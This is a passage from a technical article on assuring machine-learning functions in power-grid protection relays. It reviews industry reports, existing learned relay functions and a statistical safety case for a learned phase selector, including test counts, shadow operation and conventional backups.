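PSRC's 2023 report is the most detailed statement from protection engineers. PSRC supports learned functions where good physical models are missing, but objects to replacing proven methods without a clear justification. It asks why a neural network should do better than a relay that fails if both use the same measurements. Part of the answer is that the neural network can also use parts of the waveform that the relay filters out, as with inverter-fed faults.

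The report also warns that a scheme with a 99.9% success rate could cause dozens of errors a day across a major grid. That estimate depends heavily on what counts as a decision. NERC counted 19,370 protection operations in 2024, and a 0.1% error rate would mean about 19 errors a year. To reach 24 errors a day, the schemes would have to make 24,000 decisions a day, or roughly five on each of 5,000 protected networks. That is plausible only if the count includes disturbances in which protection should do nothing.

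For field acceptance, PSRC recommends running the system in monitoring mode for a period, starting at non-critical locations, continuing to compare it with a conventional method and keeping a backup in case it fails. It also asks for tests on at least two critical scenarios with real data. Ordinary relay testing covers thousands of cases, so two scenarios make sense only as a minimum addition to it. PSRC is too optimistic in one passage of the report, where it expects a model to do better in the field than in testing because the final version trains on more data. That holds only if field conditions match the training data, and PSRC doubts elsewhere in the report that simulations achieve this.

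Monitoring a single line would take a long time. PSRC cites about 2,000 faults a year on 620,000 km of high-voltage lines in China, or one a year for every 310 km. At that rate, a 100 km line would have a fault about every three years. Even 1,000 such lines would take more than nine years to produce the 3,000 faults from the calculation above.

Ndusorouwa reports that NERC's protection working group discussed possible uses of AI in June 2026 and set up a small group to write a short paper. Ndusorouwa also mentions research by the Electric Power Research Institute on a tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. A separate PSRC group is preparing a report on collecting and managing protection data for machine learning (PSRC, 2026).

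Grid operators and their technical associations have mostly described uses outside the trip circuit. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a source of forecasts and recommendations for control-room staff. *PACS interfaced asset management and condition monitoring using innovative technologies* (2024), from CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, proposes hosting learned functions in protection systems to help monitor equipment. In a brochure on network operation, CIGRE warns that reducing human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

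### Learned functions already in use

PSRC lists two existing applications, neither of which is used to decide whether to trip a line. The first is a neural network that helps with reclosing in a commercial relay. After a relay opens one faulted phase, the two healthy phases can sustain a weak "secondary" arc through the capacitance between the conductors. If the breaker recloses before this arc goes out, the fault returns and the relay trips the line again.

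The arc distorts the voltage on the open phase, and the distortion disappears when the arc goes out. The network in PSRC's example has only nine neurons in three layers. Its developers trained it mostly on simulations, but also on many real recordings from customers around the world. Its output is one of several weighted criteria, which include conventional checks of harmonics and voltage angle, so a single wrong result need not decide the outcome. In one recorded case, detecting the end of the arc could have cut the wait before reclosing from 1.2 to 0.5 seconds.

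This is a real protection product, but its neural network acts after the trip and has hundreds of milliseconds to produce a result. The example shows that a manufacturer can build a small neural network into a relay. We can't tell from it how reliable the network is, because PSRC illustrates its performance with only three recordings and gives no error rate.

The second application calculates settings for distance relays. It simulates faults with the network intact and with one element out of service, and scores each set of settings for delayed, unwanted and missing trips. It then uses an evolutionary algorithm, not a neural network, to search for a better set. A utility has used it on a 115 kV line. An engineer can inspect the settings before a conventional relay uses them.

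PSRC lists automated post-event analysis as an emerging application, in which a model could sort large numbers of recordings without affecting the breakers. Neither its 2023 list nor NERC's July 2026 update includes a learned classifier with authority to trip a transmission line. Such classifiers may still exist, because PSRC included only applications its members knew of and manufacturers may not disclose what runs inside their relays.

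## A safety case for learned protection, premise by premise

In a safety case, engineers explain why relay test results show that a learned function is safe enough on a particular line. Oelhaf and colleagues note that no widely adopted framework exists for evaluating and auditing machine learning in protection, so a utility would have to adapt a general method.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a checkable statement, such as "this selector picks the wrong phases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 faults on this line". Evidence is a test report, a proof or an operating record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a selector makes no errors on 2,995 simulated faults. This result supports the claim only if the simulated faults resemble those on the line, the simulated faults are independent of each other, and the installed selector is the one tested.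 Engineers who accept the test report may still disagree about whether each of these conditions holds.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, is the most detailed method for building such a case around a learned component. It divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written argument. The right-hand column applies the stages to phase selection.

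| AMLAS stage | Work for a learned phase selector |
|---|---|
| Scoping | State what the selector may do on the line and how its errors could cause harm |
| Safety requirements | Turn "open the faulted phase" into measurable limits |
| Data management | Specify, generate and check the fault records |
| Model learning | Train candidate networks, choose one and log the reasons |
| Model verification | Test the chosen network on data its developers have not seen |
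| Deployment | Install it in the relay, test it there and monitor the assumptions |

AMLAS is mainly for classifiers whose training ends before they enter service, which suits a relay. It covers only the learned component and takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. It also requires a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, counts 34 documents and other items of evidence.

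### The stated use

Take a learned phase selector on one 100 km line. A conventional distance relay decides whether there is a fault on the line and when to trip. The selector influences only which phases the breaker opens, and a conventional phase check supervises it:

| Learned selector | Conventional phase check | Breaker opens |
|---|---|---|
| One phase | Same phase, or no clear result | That phase |
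| One phase | Different phase, or several | All three |
| Several phases, "no fault", a rejected input or no answer in time | Any result | All three |

If fault current still flows 100 milliseconds after a single-phase trip signal, a timer opens all three phases.

The selector is useful when the conventional check gives no clear result, as can happen near inverter plants. Without the selector, the relay would open all three phases for every such fault. The top-level claim is that, within a stated operating range, the selector causes the breaker to open the wrong phases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 faults, and that no selector error leaves a fault connected for longer than the grid can tolerate. Opening three phases when one would do is undesirable, but it is not classed as dangerous under this claim.

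Seven premises support the claim, though they do not all carry the same weight.

### A defined operating range

The utility first writes down the conditions in which it will use the selector. These might include a source of 500 to 3,000 MVA behind the relay, fault resistance up to 100 ohms, the parallel circuit in or out of service, and a nearby solar plant running one of three approved control modes. The utility also has to specify the measurements, including the type of current transformer and the relay's filter.

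A sceptic could object that the relay can't always detect whether it is inside this range. For example, it can't measure a tree's resistance before the tree falls. By contrast, Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector approved for daylight, which works because the car can measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it fades.

The relay can monitor breaker positions, load and the plant's connection, and switch to three-phase tripping when any of them leaves the range. It cannot detect out-of-range fault resistance, arc behaviour or inception angle in time to do the same, so the tests for these have to extend well past what engineers expect on the line.

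### Data that cover the range

Hawkins and colleagues judge data by relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the selector, relevant data come from waveforms that have passed through a realistic current transformer and filter. Accurate data have labels that match the short circuit, and balanced data contain enough three-phase faults even though these are rare.

Checking that a dataset is complete partly means counting the combinations of conditions it should cover. In an AMLAS example, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction give 16,856 combinations, and the developers have to find out which are missing. The selector might need ten fault types, five positions, five resistances, four inception angles, three source strengths, three inverter control modes and two states of the parallel circuit, which give 18,000 combinations. Running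 them all on a real-time simulator at ten seconds each would take 50 hours.

All 18,000 combinations could still share one mistake, such as an inaccurate simulation model of the solar plant. The utility can compare the model with disturbances recorded at the plant, but a few recordings will not cover three control modes and every type of fault. This is probably the weakest premise for a line fed by inverters. A utility that cannot obtain a validated plant model should drop the claim for that line instead of running more simulations.

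### Independent tests

The test data must be independent of the training data. AMLAS calls for a separate verification set hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train the network to pass particular examples without fixing the general weakness those examples reveal. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the similar possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass the test.

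The tests must also be independent, which is harder to achieve. In the November assessment of learned detectors, each detector made 10.4 million window predictions. Oelhaf and colleagues do not treat these as independent, because neighbouring windows overlap heavily. The predictions came from 9,022 episodes, each tested with three random seeds. An engineer who counted windows instead of episodes would overstate the number of trials more than 1,000-fold.

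In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether detectors that find cars in laser scans keep their share of wrong detections within set limits. Neither of the two public datasets they used had enough independent recordings to show that any of the limits was met. When they counted individual frames instead, they reached definite verdicts from the same data.

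Separate simulations can also be too similar to count as independent trials. If 3,000 simulated faults consist of 300 groups of ten, and the faults in each group differ only slightly in inception angle, the data may support a claim only slightly stronger than 300 independent trials would.

In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), an assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails in at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and tests it to support the weaker claim of at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor has even a little doubt that the test results are independent, the confidence that the tests can justify first rises and then falls as successes accumulate. A very long run without failure may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that the tests are too easy or that the checking software overlooks failures.

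A utility can reduce this doubt by feeding the test equipment deliberately wrong selector outputs and confirming that it records every one as an error. It can also include in the test faults that an earlier version of the selector got wrong. Neither step proves independence, but both make it less likely that a clean record comes from a faulty test.

### Error rates within the target

The 3/n rule comes from the chance that a selector with error rate p makes no errors in n independent faults, which is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence:

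n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a limit of 1 in 100, n is 299. For 1 in 1,000 it is 2,995, and for 1 in 10,000 it is 29,956. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Higher confidence takes more trials, so by the same formula, supporting that target with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 demands without a failure.

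A selector that only just meets the limit, with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 faults without a mistake. The chance rises to 74% if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. To be likely to pass, developers therefore need a selector with an error rate about ten times lower than the one they want to claim.

A test plan that allows for one error supports the same limit with about 4,740 faults. But if the developers retrain the network to correct that error, the count starts again.

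Testing on the 18,000-combination grid can't give the error rate, because the grid weights rare combinations the same as common ones. Salako and Zhao explain that test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in real operation. Nobody knows those probabilities for a single line, because it has too few faults to show how often fault resistance exceeds 50 ohms.

The utility can avoid part of this problem by requiring the selector to pass separately in each important group. Ten fault types and three control modes give 30 groups. If the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every group, it is below 1 in 1,000 for any mixture of them. Testing every group takes 89,850 simulated faults (30 × 2,995) and just over ten days of continuous running. The utility still has to choose a distribution of resistances and positions within each group, and it should favour the difficult ones.

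These formulas don't justify the limit of 1 in 1,000. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving acceptable risk from an existing system, from standards or from the people affected. A utility could start from the consequences. If it has 1,000 similar lines with a total of 430 faults a year, then at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 faults it would open the wrong phases somewhere on its network about once every two years.

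### A detector that decides 400 times a second

The phase selector acts only after the relay has found a fault, so it makes sense to count its errors per fault. A learned detector that could trip the line on its own would also have to avoid tripping when there is no fault. With a decision every 2.5 milliseconds, it makes about 12.6 billion decisions a year. If any false indication could open the breaker, and the utility accepted one false trip per line per century, the false-trip rate would have to be below 1 in 10^12 decisions. The main error budget in the November assessment, 1 in 1,000, is about a billion times looser.

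Relays avoid such extreme requirements by ignoring most of these decisions. A starting element, for example, is a sensitive conventional check that permits a trip only for a short time after the current changes suddenly. Suppose it responds to 1,000 harmless disturbances a year and permits a trip for 200 milliseconds each time. The detector then makes 80 decisions that could cause a false trip in each disturbance, or 8 million in a century.

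Persistence logic can relax the requirement further, by an amount that depends on how strongly errors cluster. Salako and Zhao use a model with two numbers: x, the overall chance of an error, and λ, the chance that one error follows another. The chance that three given decisions in a row are all wrong is

x · λ²

If errors are independent, λ equals x and the result is x³. If overlapping windows make λ equal to 0.8, the result is 0.64x.

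| Arrangement | Highest error rate per decision for one false trip a century |
|---|---|
| Detector alone | Less than 1 in 10^12 |
| With a starting element | 1 in 8 million |
| Starting element and three indications, independent errors | 1 in 200 |
| Starting element and three indications, λ = 0.8 | About 1 in 5 million |

Persistence gives a 40,000-fold improvement when errors are independent but only about a 1.6-fold improvement when they are clustered. A developer therefore has to measure λ from complete sequences of decisions before claiming a benefit from the delay.

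The starting element makes the detector's task easier but does not reduce the operating time needed to demonstrate its reliability directly in service. Supporting a claim of one false trip per century still takes about 300 years of operation without one, or three years on 100 similar lines. Requiring a conventional element to agree before each trip helps more. If that element trips wrongly in 0.5% of disturbances and its errors are independent of the detector's, the detector can be wrong in 1 in 500 disturbances and still meet the target. About 1,500 independent disturbances without a detector error would support that rate, although shared sensors can make the two elements' errors dependent and remove much of the gain.

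### Catching unfamiliar inputs

To test whether the selector rejects unfamiliar waveforms, the utility can leave some conditions out of training, such as a fault that spreads to a second phase, a lost voltage channel or a control mode from another manufacturer. The main result is the share of these inputs that still cause a wrong single-phase trip after both the familiarity check and the conventional phase check. If 299 independent trials produce no such trip, the utility can be 95% confident that the share is below 1 in 100.

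But the limit of 1 in 100 applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as those tested, not to waveforms that nobody foresaw.

This objection is correct, so the safety case should not depend on the familiarity check. The utility can use the check to reduce errors without counting it in the calculations. Protection against unforeseen inputs then has to come from what happens after the selector gets one wrong.

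### Keeping the line protected when the selector fails

Engineers can test this premise by making the selector fail on purpose. On a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, they can stop its processor, delay its output, freeze it on phase a, or make it choose the wrong phase for every fault. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, similarly gives credit to a safeguard only when tests show that it works under realistic failure. The method has not yet been tested empirically, but this rule is sound for relays.

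Suppose the fault is on phase a and the selector picks phase b. The conventional phase check gives no clear result, so 20 milliseconds after the fault starts, the relay signals the breaker to open phase b. Fault current keeps flowing in phase a. The timer signals the breaker to open all three phases 100 milliseconds later, and the breaker takes another 50 milliseconds to do so. The fault lasts 170 milliseconds, instead of the 70 it would have lasted if the selector had picked phase a.

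An extra tenth of a second can push nearby generators out of step. A single-phase fault disturbs them much less than a three-phase fault, so many lines could tolerate the delay. But the selector might also open only one phase during a three-phase fault, and the utility has to run a stability study for the worst such error. If the grid cannot withstand 170 milliseconds, the utility must shorten the timer or keep the learned selector off that line.

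The timer might also fail together with the selector. If both use the same current transformer and it saturates, the selector may choose the wrong phase while the timer fails to detect that current is still flowing. Feeding the timer from a separate transformer core removes part of this risk, and the existing backup relays at other substations remain in place. The premise can then depend mostly on conventional equipment that engineers already know how to test.

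### Reassessment after changes

A safety case applies to one version of the selector on one version of the grid. Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the exact configuration it covers, an expiry date and a list of its dependencies. When something changes, the owner repeats only the tests that depended on it. For example, if new firmware altered one of the solar plant's three control modes, the utility would rerun a third of the 18,000 combinations in about 17 hours, and the roughly 30,000 statistical trials for that mode in another three and a half days.

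The test results from the other two modes can't replace the missing ones. Patel and Jung likewise conclude that when their detectors meet a target in one condition, this counts as evidence for another condition only after the detectors are tested there too.

This procedure starts only if the utility learns about the change. A connection agreement can require notice of new firmware, but someone can forget to give it, so the utility also needs to look for symptoms of a change. Suppose the selector and the conventional phase check usually disagree in 20 of 1,000 disturbances a year. If disagreements are independent, six or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of months, so six in a month would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) argues more generally that confidence in a safety argument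 should change as operating experience accumulates.

Monitoring will miss changes that affect only real faults, because the line may have none for years. The test evidence therefore also has an expiry date, after which the relay returns to opening all three phases until the utility has repeated the tests.

### How long shadow operation takes

In shadow operation, the selector runs on live measurements and records its decisions but does not control the breaker. AMLAS includes this among its integration tests. Shadow operation exposes the selector to real instrument transformers, real inverters and disturbances that nobody simulated, but faults are rare.

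ENTSO-E's *HVAC Nordic and Baltic Grid Disturbance Statistics 2024* (2025) gives fault rates for overhead lines in eight countries. The ten-year average is 0.43 faults per 100 km per year at 380 to 420 kV and 1.48 at 100 to 150 kV. These figures count line failures that caused or worsened a disturbance, which is not exactly the same as counting short circuits. The last two rows of the table use the 2024 fault counts.

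| Lines in shadow operation | Faults a year | Years for 299 faults | Years for 2,995 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 100 km line, 380–420 kV | 0.43 | 695 | 6,965 |
| One 100 km line, 100–150 kV | 1.48 | 202 | 2,024 |
| All 380–420 kV lines in the statistics | 108 | 2.8 | 28 |
| All 100–420 kV lines in the statistics | 778 | 0.4 | 3.8 |

A single line has too few faults for a utility to establish a selector's error rate. Pooling faults from many lines provides enough, but it assumes that an error is equally likely on every line. Suppose the selector is wrong in one fault in ten on one line and never wrong on 99 others with the same number of faults. The average error rate is 1 in 1,000, which meets the target even though the selector is dangerous on one line. Pooling also assumes that the faults are independent, but a single storm can cause dozens of similar ones.

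Grouping lines with similar sources, lengths and inverter plants makes the first assumption more plausible but leaves fewer faults in each group. Even a large pool contains few faults of the rare types. If 2% of faults are three-phase, 2,995 faults include about 60 of them, and even with no errors on those 60, the error rate for that type could still be as high as about 5%. Somebody also has to confirm the true type of every fault, which a repair crew can't always do after an arc that left no damage.

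A utility can learn much more from shadow operation about harmless disturbances than about faults. With 1,000 such disturbances a year, one line could provide a large sample within months. Many would be near-copies, such as the same capacitor bank switching every morning, so the engineer should count the kinds of disturbance as well as the total. Shadow operation on a single line is best for detecting false indications and checking the simulation, while the error rate during faults comes from hardware tests.

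### From event analysis to supervised tripping

A utility can gain experience with a model before letting it near a breaker. Srivastava splits the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

expected loss = P(error) × P(harm, given an error) × average severity of the harm

A model may have the same error rate whether it is used for event analysis, advice or tripping, but the other two factors grow as people have less time to intervene. The conditions below are one reasonable way to reflect this.

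| Use | Condition before starting | What limits the harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Event analysis | No wrong label on 299 independent recorded faults of confirmed type | An engineer compares the label with the waveforms |
| Advice to operators | Engineers have explained every error from at least a year of event analysis, and operators in a training simulator reject deliberately wrong labels | The operator checks other information before acting |
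| Supervised single-phase tripping | All seven premises have evidence for this line, including hardware tests and at least a year of shadow operation with the final version | The conventional relay, phase check and timer |

Even the condition for event analysis is hard to meet. Reviewers found only 146 faults in 300 of the French recordings, and nobody had confirmed the fault types independently. A utility without enough labelled recordings could start event analysis as an experiment, with an engineer labelling each waveform before seeing the model's output. This would also build the collection the utility needs.

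The training exercise before the advice stage matters because people can come to trust a system that is usually right. Hawkins and colleagues say this tendency, known as automation bias, should be considered when deciding how much safety depends on the model. They also describe a hospital that trials an eye-disease model for six months while clinicians can still override it. A similar trial in a control room would have to record the model's label separately from the operator's decision. Otherwise, a good operator's corrections could hide the model's errors, and the results would not apply to a trip circuit with no operator.

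A utility could arguably skip the advice stage, because a phase selector for tripping gives an operator little that event analysis does not. Shadow operation on the actual relay would provide more relevant experience. The utility should still have a period in which errors do little harm and somebody investigates each one.

### Better than today's relays, or predictable in each case

Engineers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about what standard a learned relay should meet. One possible standard is better performance than the equipment it replaces, which in North America had a misoperation rate of 5.6% in 2024. If a learned selector prevents more harmful errors than it introduces, rejecting it because it is hard to explain leaves people with a less reliable grid. AMLAS allows this kind of comparison, and gives an example in which an eye-disease model labelled 13 urgent cases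 as routine and one specialist mislabelled 20 in the same way.

A fair comparison would run the learned phase selector beside a well-set conventional selector on the same faults, and count dangerous errors separately from unnecessary three-phase trips. The 5.6% misoperation rate is far too easy a benchmark because it covers every kind of protection error, not just wrong phase selection. A new device would need only 52 protection operations without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that its misoperation rate was below 5.6%.

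An average can also hide errors that happen together. If a utility installs the same neural network on 500 lines, an unfamiliar inverter response could cause errors on many of them during one storm. Conventional relays can share a design flaw too, but their individual settings make some errors less likely to coincide.

The alternative standard is that engineers can predict and explain each decision. Zhang and Li conclude that industry has a crucial need for more interpretable neural networks in safety-critical uses. Explanations are useful after a misoperation, as they were at the wind farm in 2014. Engineers may be unable to explain a neural network's decisions even if it gives the right answer more often.

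Simple logic also has a statistical advantage. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider software that may contain no serious faults at all. If P0 is the probability that it is fault-free, and otherwise it fails with probability p per demand, the chance of surviving n demands is

P0 + (1 − P0) · (1 − p)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not. If careful inspection justifies 90% confidence that a timer's logic has no faults, there is at least a 90% chance that the logic will never fail, however long it runs. Nobody can claim this for a neural network that is known to make occasional errors. Salako and Zhao similarly distinguish reactor protection software, which may be simple enough to be free of faults, from the machine-learning software in driverless cars, which is not.

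But predictability alone is not enough. The relay at the wind farm followed its rules exactly and still picked the wrong phase. An engineer who insists on explainable decisions has to accept some errors that a less transparent method might avoid.

In this example, the utility can apply different standards to different parts of the scheme. The distance relay, the phase check and the timer determine whether the line ends up disconnected, so engineers should be able to predict what they will do in every case. The learned selector determines how often one phase opens instead of three, so a fair comparison with the existing selector is a reasonable test. A learned detector that could trip the line by itself would also have to be predictable in every case, and testing alone cannot provide the evidence for that.
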